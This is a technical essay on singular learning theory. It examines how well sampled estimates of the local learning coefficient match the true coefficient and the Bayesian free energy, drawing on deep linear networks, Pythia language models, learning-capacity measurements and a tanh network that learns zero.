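The threshold also depends on how the network is parameterized. Dividing the incoming weights of a ReLU layer by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it multiplies the curvatures of the incoming weights by 10,000. With the ResNet18 values of nβ and γ, and a chain long enough to reach equilibrium, a direction whose curvature goes from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 contributes 0.002 to λ̂ before rescaling and 0.49 after. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is the same for both versions. They also find that λ̂ stays constant over eight orders of magnitude of such rescaling, but only with a modified sampler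 whose correction matrix they set by hand to cancel the rescaling. They note that in practice an algorithm would have to learn this matrix.

### What the Hessian rank says about the true coefficient

The rank r of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the population loss is the number of directions with nonzero curvature, however slight. It gives bounds on the local learning coefficient:

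r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

The lower bound, in which r is the smallest rank among the minima in the neighbourhood, is a standard result. It holds because higher-order terms cannot flatten a direction that already curves upward. The upper bound comes from a proof on an online forum rather than a reviewed paper, but the proof is short enough to check. Let u be the r curved coordinates and v the d − r flat ones. The loss cannot have a cubic term in v alone, because the loss would then drop below its minimum on one side. Close to the minimum, the loss therefore exceeds its minimum value by at most a constant times |u|² + |v|⁴. All parameters with |u| below a multiple of ε^(1/2) and |v| below a multiple of ε^(1/4) then have a loss within ε of the minimum, and their volume is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d−r)/4).

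λ can reach the upper bound, as it does for the loss a²b² at the origin. The Hessian there is zero, which gives bounds of 0 and 1/2, and λ is 1/2.

For large networks the interval is wide. With a million parameters and a rank of 1,000, λ can be anywhere from 500 to 250,250. The rank is also hard to determine, because counting nonzero eigenvalues numerically requires a cutoff. In the million-parameter example, any cutoff above 10⁻⁸ gives a rank of 1,000 when the true rank is a million.

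*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) measures complexity by the Hessian rank, which it notes is an upper bound on MacKay's effective dimension. So in the quadratic case, if the two losses have the same curvatures, λ̂ is below r/2, while λ is at least r/2. A small λ̂ is therefore compatible with any λ up to d/2.

### Training loss and population loss

Watanabe's λ is the exponent for the population loss, but the estimator perturbs the training loss around weights that an optimiser fitted to the same data. The two losses often have very different curvatures when d exceeds n. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator uses the data twice and report no adverse effects in their experiments. In a regular model with far more data than parameters, measuring the rise in loss from the fitted weights instead of from w0 raises λ̂ by only about one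 part in log n, or roughly 9 per cent at n = 50,000.

Hodgkinson and colleagues study networks that minimise squared error and fit their training data exactly, with more parameters d than numerical targets N, where N is n times the number of outputs per input. They assume that the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the N fitted outputs with respect to the d parameters, has full rank N at the exact fits. Any small change in the N outputs can then be produced by some small change in the weights, and the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension d − N.

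Near an exact fit, full rank allows a smooth, invertible change of coordinates in which the first N coordinates are the errors on the N targets. The training loss is proportional to the sum of the squared errors and does not depend on the other d − N coordinates. The change of coordinates does not alter the learning coefficient, so its value for the training loss is exactly N/2, with multiplicity 1.

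At an exact fit, at most N curvatures are nonzero, so in the quadratic approximation λ̂ cannot exceed N/2. This bound holds whatever the network has learned, even if the labels are random. For a network with one output, it means λ̂ is at most n/2. When d is much larger than N, λ̂ must also be far below d/2. If ResNet18 were trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error, N would be 500,000, and λ̂ could be at most 250,000, which is less than 5 per cent of d/2.

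The two coefficients differ widely in the first section's linear regression, which has 1,000 weights and 100 samples. The population loss curves equally in all 1,000 directions, so λ is 500. The training loss has curvature 10 in 100 directions and zero in the other 900. With the default β and γ = 1, the estimator gives 49.8, which is about n/2 and a tenth of λ.

An estimate far below N/2 means that most of the fitted targets do not constrain the weights separately above the threshold. Networks whose hidden units square their input are an example. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that with at least as many hidden units as inputs, the local learning coefficient λ of such a network is half the number of identifiable dimensions, the independent ways in which its function can change. With 10 inputs and one output, the function is a quadratic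 polynomial in 10 variables and has 66 coefficients, so λ is 33. With 1,000 hidden units, the network has 12,001 parameters, and λ is still 33.

With 50 samples in general position, the training loss of this network has a learning coefficient of 25, which is N/2 and depends only on the sample size. With 1,000 samples, N/2 is 500 but the coefficient is 33. This small coefficient reflects the model and agrees with the population value, even though the network still has 12 times as many parameters as data.

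Lau and colleagues' main accuracy test does not cover networks with more parameters than targets. Their largest deep linear networks have about 100 million parameters and a million samples, so d is about 100 times n. But each network has at least 500 outputs, which makes at least 500 million targets. The labels contain no noise, and a million samples are more than enough to determine a linear map with at most 3,000 inputs, so the training loss and the population loss have the same minima and the same learning coefficient.

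The N/2 result does not apply directly to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which include the ResNet18 and digit networks in the table. Hodgkinson and colleagues exclude this case. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so no finite weights fit the data exactly. Each sample also contributes less curvature as the network becomes more confident. For two classes, this curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, so a sample with p = 0.999 contributes about 250 times less than one with p = 0.5. Continued training can therefore push directions below the threshold and lower λ̂ even if no predicted class changes.

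### Which patterns in text the estimate responds to

For language models, the weights w* are usually not a minimum of the population loss, so strictly speaking the local learning coefficient at w* does not exist. Estimates are nonetheless stable. Chen and Murfet suggest, as a partial explanation, that the estimator responds to a simplified version of the data distribution.

Chen and Murfet treat the probabilities of the next tokens given the preceding ones as a matrix and take its singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into patterns, called modes, ordered by size. In a large text corpus, one of the strongest modes links openings such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" with a comma, and another links "in order" and "in response" with "to". For two tokens that occur only as a pair, the size of the mode is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability one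 in a million has a mode of size 0.001. Dropping all modes below some cutoff leaves a coarser distribution, which they call the effective true distribution.

They then compare two sampling chains with the same starting point and the same noise, one using the true distribution and one using the coarser one. Let A be a bound on the difference between the two loss gradients and B a bound on the difference between the two losses, everywhere the chains go. With a constant step size and large enough batches and samples, the two values of λ̂ differ, with high probability, by less than about

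nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

where Q bounds the slope of the loss and M bounds its curvature. With the Pythia settings and, say, Q = 10 and M = 20, this is 10A + 20B. If A is below 0.05 and B is below 0.025, the two estimates are within 1 of each other, and the estimator cannot tell the distributions apart.

Chen and Murfet argue that A and B are plausibly small because, for instance, a network without the capacity to memorise rare pairs should have little gradient towards learning them. The theorem also requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 for these settings. They found no measurements of M for large transformers, but cite an estimated largest curvature of 150 for a ResNet with 270,000 parameters. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120.

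The limit γ/(nβ) equals the threshold in the quadratic formula, so the theorem applies only when every curvature is below that threshold and each direction contributes less than 1/4 to λ̂. In that regime, λ̂ lies between nβ/(4γ) and nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. It is closer to a measure of total curvature than to a count of directions, and its size depends largely on the user's choice of nβ/γ.

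Chen and Murfet describe β as controlling the resolution. As β increases, the bound stays small only if A and B shrink, so the cutoff has to move to include rarer patterns. They suggest the trained weights may be close to a minimum for the patterns the network has learned, even though they are not a minimum for the full distribution. They say this does not completely resolve the puzzle. The theorem limits how far the two estimates can differ, but it does not bound the gap between λ̂ and the λ of either distribution.

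## Measured coefficients against parameter and sample counts

Every published estimate covered here is far below half the number of parameters. Step 2 of the small-coefficient defence also requires λ̂ to be far below the number of samples, and whether it is depends on what counts as a sample.

For an image classifier, a sample is an image. For a language model, it could be a token or a whole sequence of tokens. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* treats each stretch of text as long as the model's context window as one independent sample. This suits the theory better, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The choice determines whether the largest Pythia language model in the study has more parameters than samples. Pythia models train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so by the study's last checkpoint, at 90,000 steps, a model has seen 92 million sequences, or 189 billion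 tokens. The largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is about 75 times the number of sequences but 1/27 of the number of tokens.

Physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation, raise a similar question. Their samples are points in space and time where the equation's error, called the residual, is measured. Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained such a network on a heat equation. Training drew fresh points at every step, at least 400,000 in all, but λ̂ was estimated from a fixed set of 256.

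In the table, a dash means that the source plots its estimates without printing a value.

| Network | Source | d | n | nβ | γ | λ̂ | λ̂/(d/2) | λ̂/n | Is d above n? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, small | Lau and colleagues | 10³ to 10⁵ | 10⁵ or 10⁶ inputs | 8,690 or 72,400 | 1 | – | – | – | No |
| Deep linear, medium | Lau and colleagues | about 10⁶ | 10⁶ inputs | 72,400 | 1 | – | – | – | About equal |
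| Deep linear, large | Lau and colleagues | 10⁷ to 10⁸ | 10⁶ inputs | 72,400 | 1 | – | – | – | Yes |
| ReLU network, handwritten digits | Lau and colleagues | 1,863,690 | 60,000 images | 5,450 | 100 | about 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | Yes |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Lau and colleagues | about 11 million | 50,000 images | 4,620 | 1 | – | – | – | Yes |
| Two-layer transformer | Lau and colleagues | 3,355,016 | 5 million sequences | 22 | 100 | – | – | – | No |
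| Pythia, 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters | *Compressibility Measures Complexity* | 14 million to 6.9 billion | 2 to 92 million sequences | 30 | 300 | hundreds | below 0.02% | below 0.0005 | In sequences, mostly; in tokens, rarely |
| Physics-informed network | Barajas-Solano | 20,601 | 256 points | 46 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.09% | 0.04 | Yes, but not if training points count |

For the transformer, Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log 100, where 100 is the batch size, and the table assumes they also used n = 100. Barajas-Solano's parameter count of 20,601 is right for three hidden layers of 100 units, but the paper describes two layers of 50, which would have 2,751 parameters. The measured coefficient would then be 0.7 per cent of d/2, which is still small.

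The small deep linear networks and the transformer have fewer parameters than samples, so they say nothing about the case in dispute.

### The deep linear check

The large deep linear networks are the only ones in the table with both a known λ and more parameters than samples. Their λ comes from a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024, and it depends only on the layer widths and the rank r of the matrix that the whole network implements.

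Call a layer's width minus r its excess, and count the input and output as layers. Start with the two narrowest layers, then keep adding the next narrowest as long as its excess is at most S/ℓ. Here S is the sum of the excesses chosen so far, and ℓ is the number of chosen layers minus one. Then

λ = r(H_in + H_out − r)/2 + P/2 − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where H_in and H_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs, P is the sum of the products of all pairs of chosen excesses, and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ. The first term is half the number of independent ways in which a matrix of rank r can change without changing its rank. The other terms come from the spare width. For a chain with one unit per layer that implements zero, the formula gives 1/2, in agreement with the earlier calculation.

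A larger example has 25 weight matrices between layers of widths 500, 600, and so on up to 3,000, with 500 inputs and 3,000 outputs. It has 89.5 million parameters, so d/2 is 44.75 million. If the network implements the zero map, the chosen layers have widths 500, 600, 700 and 800, and λ is about 128,000. If it implements a map of rank 500, the highest possible, λ is 750,000. In both cases λ is below 2 per cent of d/2. With a million samples, however, λ/n is between 0.13 and 0.75, so λ is not far below the number of samples, although it is far below the three billion targets.

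Lau and colleagues generated random networks of this kind in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. They chose the depth and widths at random, lowered the rank of about half the weight matrices, and drew each input coordinate uniformly between −10 and 10. They used 100,000 samples for the two smallest classes and a million for the rest, so n grew tenfold while d grew a hundred-thousandfold. The sampler's step size and chain length also changed from class to class. They report 545 experiments, 147 of them in the two largest classes.

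The estimates closely follow the line λ̂ = λ over the whole range, whether the sampler starts at the true weights or at weights found by training. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but give no summary number. The comparison omits runs whose chains diverged. The formula gives the global λ, the smallest of the local coefficients, while the estimator measures the local coefficient at one randomly chosen minimum. Lau and colleagues expect the two to be close but are not certain.

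In every size class, n is more than 300 times the largest number of inputs, so the data determine the function. The check therefore shows that the estimator works for large d in that case, but it does not test a network that can memorise its data.

The check also does not involve the free energy. For the rank-500 example, λ log n is about 10.4 million nats at a million samples, but the plot of λ̂ against λ would look the same whether the expansion's remainder were 10 nats or 10 million.

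Lau and colleagues compared two samplers on a ReLU network with about 850 parameters, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. One sampler used small batches, and the other used all the data and corrected for numerical errors. Their estimates agreed at every sample size, including 100, where the network has more parameters than samples. This shows that small batches make little difference to the estimates, but the true λ is unknown for this network, so both samplers could be wrong by the same amount. Furman and Lau say that testing accuracy in nonlinear networks will require new mathematics to supply the true values.

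### Where the estimate moves and λ does not

Even in deep linear networks, λ̂ can depart from λ. Furman and Lau tracked the estimate while training networks with five inputs and five outputs. They replaced the labels with the network's own outputs so that the current weights were always a minimum. During training, the network learned maps of increasing rank, and λ̂ rose in steps that matched the drops in the loss. They take this as a sign that λ̂ can detect changes in a network's internal structure.

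However, if the hidden layers have more than 10 units, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 12.5 for every rank from zero to five, because the extra width exactly offsets the lower rank. The stepwise changes in λ̂ must then come from the estimator's resolution. These chains had only 100 steps, compared with at least 10,000 in the accuracy check, and the quadratic calculation in the previous section gives them a curvature threshold of about 9. When the network learns a new component, its weights grow and some curvatures probably cross that threshold.

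This is useful for studying training, since a change in λ̂ reflects a real change in the loss surface. But it also means that λ̂ can be low in a half-trained network even if λ never changed.

### Image classifiers and the heat equation

The network trained on handwritten digits is the clearest image example, because it has 31 times as many parameters as images and λ̂ is only about 1,000. Lau and colleagues trained it 80 times on the same data, and the estimates varied little between runs. The estimates could still be wrong, because a sampler that always stops too early would also give similar results each time.

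For ResNet18, they varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum, with five random seeds for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum gave lower coefficient estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero in all cases. They kept the sampler settings fixed within each comparison and removed negative or divergent estimates by hand. They say these estimates "cannot be calibrated" because the true values are unknown, and are useful mainly for comparing models that share a context.

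The physics-informed network gives better evidence that the learning coefficient's absolute size is meaningful. Barajas-Solano measured a coefficient of about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed, although the trained weights were very different. A regular model with that coefficient would have 19 parameters.

He also varied the assumed noise level σ, which sets the units of the loss. Going from σ = 1 to σ = 0.1 multiplies the loss by 100, which has the same effect on the estimate as raising nβ from 46 to about 4,600. The estimates rose only slightly over this hundredfold change in resolution, so they probably count a definite set of directions. At σ = 0.01 the estimates were often negative, so the stable range does not extend that far.

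This is the kind of evidence needed for the defence, but it comes from a small network with two inputs and one output. The equation also has a smooth, simple solution, so a small coefficient is not surprising.

### Learning capacity

It is possible to avoid sampling around trained weights altogether. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimate complexity from how fast the test loss falls as the training set grows. If U(N) is the average test loss after N samples, the learning capacity is

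C(N) = −N² dU/dN.

If the test loss has the form U∞ + λ/N, as Watanabe's theory predicts for large N, then C(N) equals λ. At finite N, C(N) and λ can differ.

Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, fitted a smooth curve to the test losses and differentiated it. They used ordinary optimisers, so their test losses come from individual trained networks, whereas the theory applies to the Bayesian average. The table gives their results at the largest sample size.

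| Network | Data | Weights | N | C | C/(d/2) | C/N | Is d above N? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits, two classes | 78,902 | 50,000 | 609 ± 560 | 1.5% | 0.012 | Yes |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits, two classes | 43,746 | 50,000 | 231 ± 204 | 1.1% | 0.005 | No |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 50,000 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 3.5% | 0.09 | Yes |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 50,000 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 3.9% | 0.12 | Yes |
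| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 2 million | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.09% | 0.003 | Yes |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 2 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.2% | 0.007 | Yes |

These numbers support step 2 better than most of the sampled estimates do, because they don't depend on a choice of γ or nβ. The capacities are far below both N and d/2, although the digit results have error bars nearly as large as the values. The capacity also depends on the data. The same 78,902-weight network had a capacity of 1,117 on the hardest synthetic task and 70 on the easiest.

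But capacity changes with N. For many of the networks, it is flat at small N, rises steeply, and flattens again at large N. Chen and colleagues usually fitted a sigmoid, which assumes both plateaus, but a polynomial fit gave similar values. For AllCNN and the LSTM, capacity was still rising at the largest N, so their values in the table are probably below the eventual λ.

The flat region at small N doesn't show that a model is simple, because capacity is also low when a model has barely started to learn. In the earlier linear regression with 1,000 weights, now with random inputs, each sample determines one direction out of 1,000, so after N samples the excess test loss is about ½ log(1,001 − N). At N = 100 this is 3.40 nats, hardly better than the 3.45 nats with no data. The capacity there is N²/(2(1,001 − N)), or 5.5, although λ is 500.

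If the capacity C had reached its final value at the largest N, further data could reduce the test loss by only about C/N. This is 0.012 nats for the fully connected network, whose test loss is 0.09, and 0.12 for the Wide ResNet, whose test loss is 0.43. Either more data would not remove the rest of the loss, or the capacity would rise again at larger N. The first is quite possible with the optimisers used here, since a network can be overconfident on test images however much data it was trained on.

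Chen and colleagues also compared the capacity with an effective dimension from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomised predictors. The two had the same order of magnitude, but they ranked sample sizes consistently for the fully connected network (rank correlation 0.99) and not for LeNet (0.2, which could be chance). For choosing between architectures, the capacity's rank correlation with test loss was 0.40 on digits, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and about zero on text.

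### Compressing the Pythia models

For large language models, the main independent check on λ̂ is compression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* rounds each weight of a Pythia model to one of a limited set of values and finds the fewest values that keep the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. It compares this number with λ̂ at the same checkpoint, for nine model sizes and checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000.

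Models with a higher λ̂ needed finer rounding. The relation was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 for each model in the fit. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the range stops at step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable. Compressibility tracked λ̂ less closely under other kinds of damage to the weights. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with lower-rank ones, compressibility mostly followed λ̂, but for the largest model it levelled off late in training. Noise proportional to each weight produced the expected trend, while noise of a fixed size produced more complicated results. Removing attention heads produced curves too rugged to compare.

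The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because both λ̂ and the number of rounding values increase during training, and any two quantities that rise smoothly with time will correlate. The study's plots against training step look much like its plots against λ̂. A stronger test would compare models at the same training step that differ in λ̂ for some other reason.

The study's theory also predicts that rounding needs about (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits per weight for a loss tolerance ε. With λ = 300, ε = 0.5 and 6.9 billion parameters, this gives 0.00000004 bits per weight. Any rounding scheme with at least two values uses at least one bit, so the prediction is too low by a factor of more than 20 million. The formula holds only for small ε and omits the constant factor in the low-loss volume, and a grid of cubes covers a thin, curved region inefficiently. λ̂ may also be far below λ. The experiment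 cannot separate these explanations. If the missing constant explains the error, it matters much more than λ in these models.

So the compression results support using λ̂ to follow one model through training under fixed settings, but not treating an estimate of a few hundred as the learning coefficient of a language model. The study lists "unrealistic values for large networks" among the problems with current estimates, and describes the estimates as meaningful at best up to the unknown effect of the temperature.

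### How far from the minimum the sampler goes

Dividing λ̂ by nβ gives the average rise in loss of the sampled networks, which makes it possible to see what each estimate describes.

For the digit network it is 1,000/5,450, or 0.18 nats. The trained network misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 of its training images, so the sampled networks fit noticeably worse. For the physics-informed network, the sampled networks have a typical residual of about 0.64, compared with 0.004 for the trained one.

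For Pythia the rise in loss is much larger. An estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means an average rise of 3.3 nats per token, and an estimate of 300 means 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the estimates describe a region in which the model has lost much or nearly all of what it learned. If λ were 300, the average loss under the posterior after 92 million sequences would be only about 0.000003 nats above the minimum.

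The study calls the default β = 1/log n too small for stable estimation, but with 92 million samples that default would give nβ of about 5 million, far above 30.

Step 2 therefore holds for λ̂, and the learning-capacity results give it some support that does not depend on a sampler. For λ, it has been checked directly only in deep linear networks, where λ is small compared with d/2 but can be close to the number of samples. Elsewhere, the errors from the previous section mostly lower λ̂, so the published values are closer to lower bounds on λ, but the defence needs an upper bound.

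## From one resolution to the whole free energy

An estimate λ̂ describes the loss surface at a single inverse temperature β. The free energy depends on every β from 0, where the sampler draws from the prior, to 1, where it draws from the posterior. Step 3 of the defence therefore has to justify using one temperature in place of all the others, and an exact identity shows what that justification would require.

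### The identity

Let Z(β) be the prior average of exp(−nβL_n(w)), so that F_n = −log Z(1). Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, differentiates −log Z(β) and finds that its slope at β is the average of nL_n over parameters sampled at that temperature. A normalised prior integrates to one, so −log Z(0) = 0. Adding up the slopes from 0 to 1 therefore gives the whole free energy. With λ̂(β) = nβ(E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), where E_β is the average at inverse temperature β, this becomes

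F_n = nL_n(w*) + ∫₀¹ λ̂(β)/β dβ.

The derivation takes no limit and doesn't need an analytic loss, so the identity holds for any d and any n.

Since dβ/β = d(log β), the integral is the area under the curve of λ̂ against log β. Between β = 1/n and β = 1, log β increases by log n. If λ̂ is constant over that range and negligible below it, the area is λ̂ log n, and the defence works. If λ̂ varies, multiplying its value at one β by log n gives only a guess at the area.

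Plummer also takes the second derivative, which is minus the variance of nL_n. (He prints it without the minus sign, though his formula for the specific heat includes it.) So the average loss can only fall as β rises, and if w* minimises the training loss, the area is at least λ̂(β) for every β up to 1. A single estimate guarantees little more than this lower bound.

The identity uses samples from the prior and the likelihood, but the estimator behind published estimates replaces the prior with a Gaussian pull towards the trained weights. The resulting area is the free energy for a prior centred on w*, and nobody could have written down that prior before seeing the data. The estimates also cover very little of the range of β. For the Pythia checkpoint with 92 million training sequences, log β spans 18.3 units between β = 1/n and β = 1. The sampler ran at nβ = 30, which leaves the upper 14.9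 units unmeasured.

### A spectrum without a gap

Consider a model with a million parameters, a standard normal prior and a quadratic population loss, ½ Σ h_i w_i², with curvatures h_i = 1/i². The first curvature is 1, the hundredth is 0.0001 and the last is 10⁻¹². Using the population loss instead of the training loss keeps noise out of the comparison. The area is then ½ Σ log(1 + nh_i), which is 154 nats at n = 10,000.

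A linear regression whose i-th input has variance 1/i² behaves almost identically. With unit noise and true weights drawn from the prior, the randomness of the inputs lowers the average complexity term by less than a nat.

All the curvatures are positive, so the model is regular and λ is d/2, or 500,000. This makes λ log n 4.6 million nats, about 30,000 times the true complexity term. Including the constant remainder doesn't help, because the tiny curvatures contribute −12.8 million nats, which brings the total to −8.2 million. The expansion becomes accurate only when n is far above 10¹², so that the data outweigh the prior even in the flattest direction.

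The estimator does much better than λ. At the default β = 1/log n, λ̂ is 25.6 and λ̂ log n is 236 nats, which is the right order of magnitude but 82 nats too high. At β = 1, λ̂ is 78.3 and λ̂ log n is 721 nats.

At the default temperature, a model with 51 curvatures equal to 1 and the rest zero has a λ̂ of 25.5, almost the same as the previous model, but its complexity term is 235 nats. The table breaks down the two totals.

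| Range of β | Curvatures 1/i²: λ̂ at the top of the range | Nats contributed | 51 equal curvatures: λ̂ at the top of the range | Nats contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 23.2 | 43.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 56.5 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 24.6 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 78.3 | 106.8 | 25.5 | 58.7 |
| Total | | 154 | | 235 |

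The curves cross near β = 0.11, where they happen to be measured by default, so the estimates are nearly equal despite a difference of 81 nats between the models. If the two models fitted the data equally well, the odds would favour the first by about 10³⁵ to 1.

For the 1/i² spectrum, the error also grows with the sample size. When n is large but well below d², λ̂(β) is close to (π/4)√(nβ), and the complexity term is close to (π/2)√n. Multiplying λ̂(1/log n) by log n therefore overestimates the complexity term by a factor of ½√(log n), which is 1.5 at 10,000 samples, 1.9 at a million and 2.3 at a billion.

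In this model, λ̂ at β = 1 predicts generalization error well, even though λ̂(1) log n is nearly five times too large for the total complexity term. On average, each new sample adds the current generalization error to the complexity term, and that increment is almost exactly λ̂(1)/n, or 0.0078 nats at 10,000 samples. The estimate at the default temperature, 25.6, would predict only a third of the error.

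Chen and colleagues also start from the limit when they work out the learning capacity for a quadratic loss with a Gaussian prior. Their formula, half the number of parameters d, minus a correction for low curvatures, assumes that the data dominate the prior in every direction. For the 1/i² spectrum the correction is far larger than d/2, so the formula gives a negative capacity, whereas the exact capacity at 10,000 samples is 39.

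λ is sensitive to tiny changes in the 51-curvature model. Raising all 999,949 zero curvatures to 10⁻¹² increases λ from 25.5 to 500,000, but increases the complexity term at 10,000 samples by only 0.005 nats. Dmitry Vaintrob argues more generally, in the forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that exact singularity is special and almost any small mismatch between an idealised loss and the real one destroys it, so the two losses need not have the same λ.

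### A network that learns zero

The 1/i² model is regular, so a defender could say that it isn't the kind of model Watanabe's theory is for. Vaintrob's main example, the network that learns zero in *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, answers this, because it suits the theory. With 128 tanh units and no biases, the network computes

f(x) = a1 tanh(b1x) + … + a128 tanh(b128x).

The loss is analytic, and its minimum is singular even with unlimited data.

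Vaintrob expands f in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under Gaussian inputs. The loss is then proportional to a sum of squared coefficients, one for each polynomial degree k. He calls these terms modes. Only odd degrees occur because tanh is an odd function. The size of the high modes depends on where tanh becomes infinite for complex inputs. The nearest such point is π/2 from the real line, so the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly like e^(−π√k). Vaintrob plotted the coefficients of random networks with input weights between −1 and 1 and found this kind of decay.

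If a mode's squared coefficient is well below 1/n, the mode changes the total loss on n samples by much less than a nat, so the samples barely constrain it. Ignoring constant factors, degree k matters only if k is below (log n/π)². At a million samples this bound is about 19, which leaves ten odd modes. Each mode can add at most ½ to λ̂, so λ̂ is at most about 5. For general n, the same count bounds λ̂ by about (log n)²/(4π²).

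Vaintrob conjectures that λ̂ grows as c(log n)² for some constant c. The identity then gives his cubic law for the free energy, because the area under the curve c(log nβ)² is c(log n)³/3. The product λ̂(1) log n would be three times this cubic term.

His sampling experiment agreed with this conjecture. It used the loss for infinite data, with β in place of n. He concludes that the singular structure is visible only "at data sizes larger than the size of the visible universe".

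### The corrected limit

Vaintrob's limit of 64, which he has since accepted was wrong, came from counting parameters. If all the output weights are zero, the network outputs zero whatever its 128 input weights are, so λ is at most half the number of remaining parameters, which is 128/2 = 64. That upper bound is correct, but the singularity makes λ much smaller.

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates a formula that he and Aoyagi published in 2005 for the case of one input and one output:

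λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2),

where H is the number of hidden units and s is √H rounded down. With H = 128, s is 11 and λ is 260/46, or 5.65. Watanabe assumes inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, but the formula depends only on which powers of the input the data can tell apart, so the same value should hold for Gaussian inputs.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) explains λ as half the number of powers in the activation's Taylor series that the input weights can cover, where each power takes as many weights as its degree. With 128 input weights, the powers 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 21 take 121 in total. The remaining 7 weights cover 7/23 of the next power. The count is therefore about 11.3, and λ is half of this, again 5.65.

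How much each mode adds to λ reflects the geometry near the origin. Shrinking the input weights weakens a mode of degree 21 far more than a mode of degree 1, so the network can keep all the high modes small at once by shrinking the same 128 weights. In general Kurumadani's rule gives only an upper bound on λ, but with one input it matches the known exact values.

How much of Vaintrob's argument still holds after the correction depends on the sample size at which the ceiling (log n)²/(4π²) reaches the limit. This takes about 7 × 10²¹ samples for a limit of 64 and about 3 million for a limit of 5.65.

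This is an early estimate of when the limit could appear. The count drops constant factors, which could shift it by an order of magnitude or more. It also treats the modes as independent, although they all depend on the same weights, so λ̂ could stay below the ceiling. And the derivation of λ relies on input weights that shrink with n, as n^(−t) in Watanabe's analysis, where t is about 1/(4√H). At a width of 128, they halve only after about 4 × 10¹³ samples.

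The inputs matter even more. For inputs between −1 and 1 and an input weight of one, the squared coefficients fall by a factor of about 12 per degree, instead of decaying like e^(−π√k). The mode of degree 21 is then of order 10⁻²², and the count again gives roughly 10²² samples. The learning coefficient λ is 5.65 in both cases, so it does not determine when the expansion starts to work.

Wider networks also need more samples. For Gaussian inputs, the count is about 80 billion when H = 1,024 and λ = 16. It rises to 2 × 10¹⁹ when H = 10,000 and λ = 50, though that network has only 20,000 parameters. The required log n grows like the fourth root of the width, whereas under the mistaken limit it would grow like the square root. After the correction, Vaintrob's own example no longer needs an astronomical number of samples, but larger versions of it still do.

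Even after λ̂ reaches its limit, the free energy depends on how λ̂ grew earlier. Suppose that λ̂ in the 128-unit network follows the ceiling up to 3 million samples and then stays at 5.65. At 3 million samples, the complexity term is 28 nats, while λ log n is 84. From then on the two grow at the same rate, so λ log n stays 56 nats too high. At a trillion samples it is 156 nats, while the complexity term is 100. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a bounded remainder.

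Formulas for λ in wide networks can involve limits of their own. Watanabe also bounds λ for networks with many inputs and outputs. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, he gives an upper bound of 13,737, using an approximation for very large numbers of hidden units. At this width, the exact expression and Kurumadani's formula both give 170,000, which is 12 times the published figure but still far below half of the network's two million parameters.

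### Linear networks

Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, had pointed out the error in the limit. He found Vaintrob's slow growth plausible for tanh but objected to extending it to other networks. With a linear activation, for example, the network computes (a1b1 + … + aHbH)x, which has only one mode, and λ is ½ at every width above one.

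With 128 units and standard normal weights, the sum of products is nearly Gaussian with variance 128, so the complexity term is close to ½ log(1 + 128n). At 100 samples, λ̂ is within 0.01 per cent of ½, although the network has 256 parameters. The remainder is ½ log 128, or about 2.4 nats. In a wider network, λ̂ gets close to ½ with fewer samples, and the remainder grows only as ½ log H, where H is the number of units. So having more parameters than samples doesn't by itself rule out the expansion.

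Gerraty also cites Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) for softmax and ReLU networks whose learning coefficients don't grow with width either. He expects a similar result about sample size for these networks but doesn't derive one. He would need more than a width-independent λ, since the bounded inputs above changed the sample size without changing λ.

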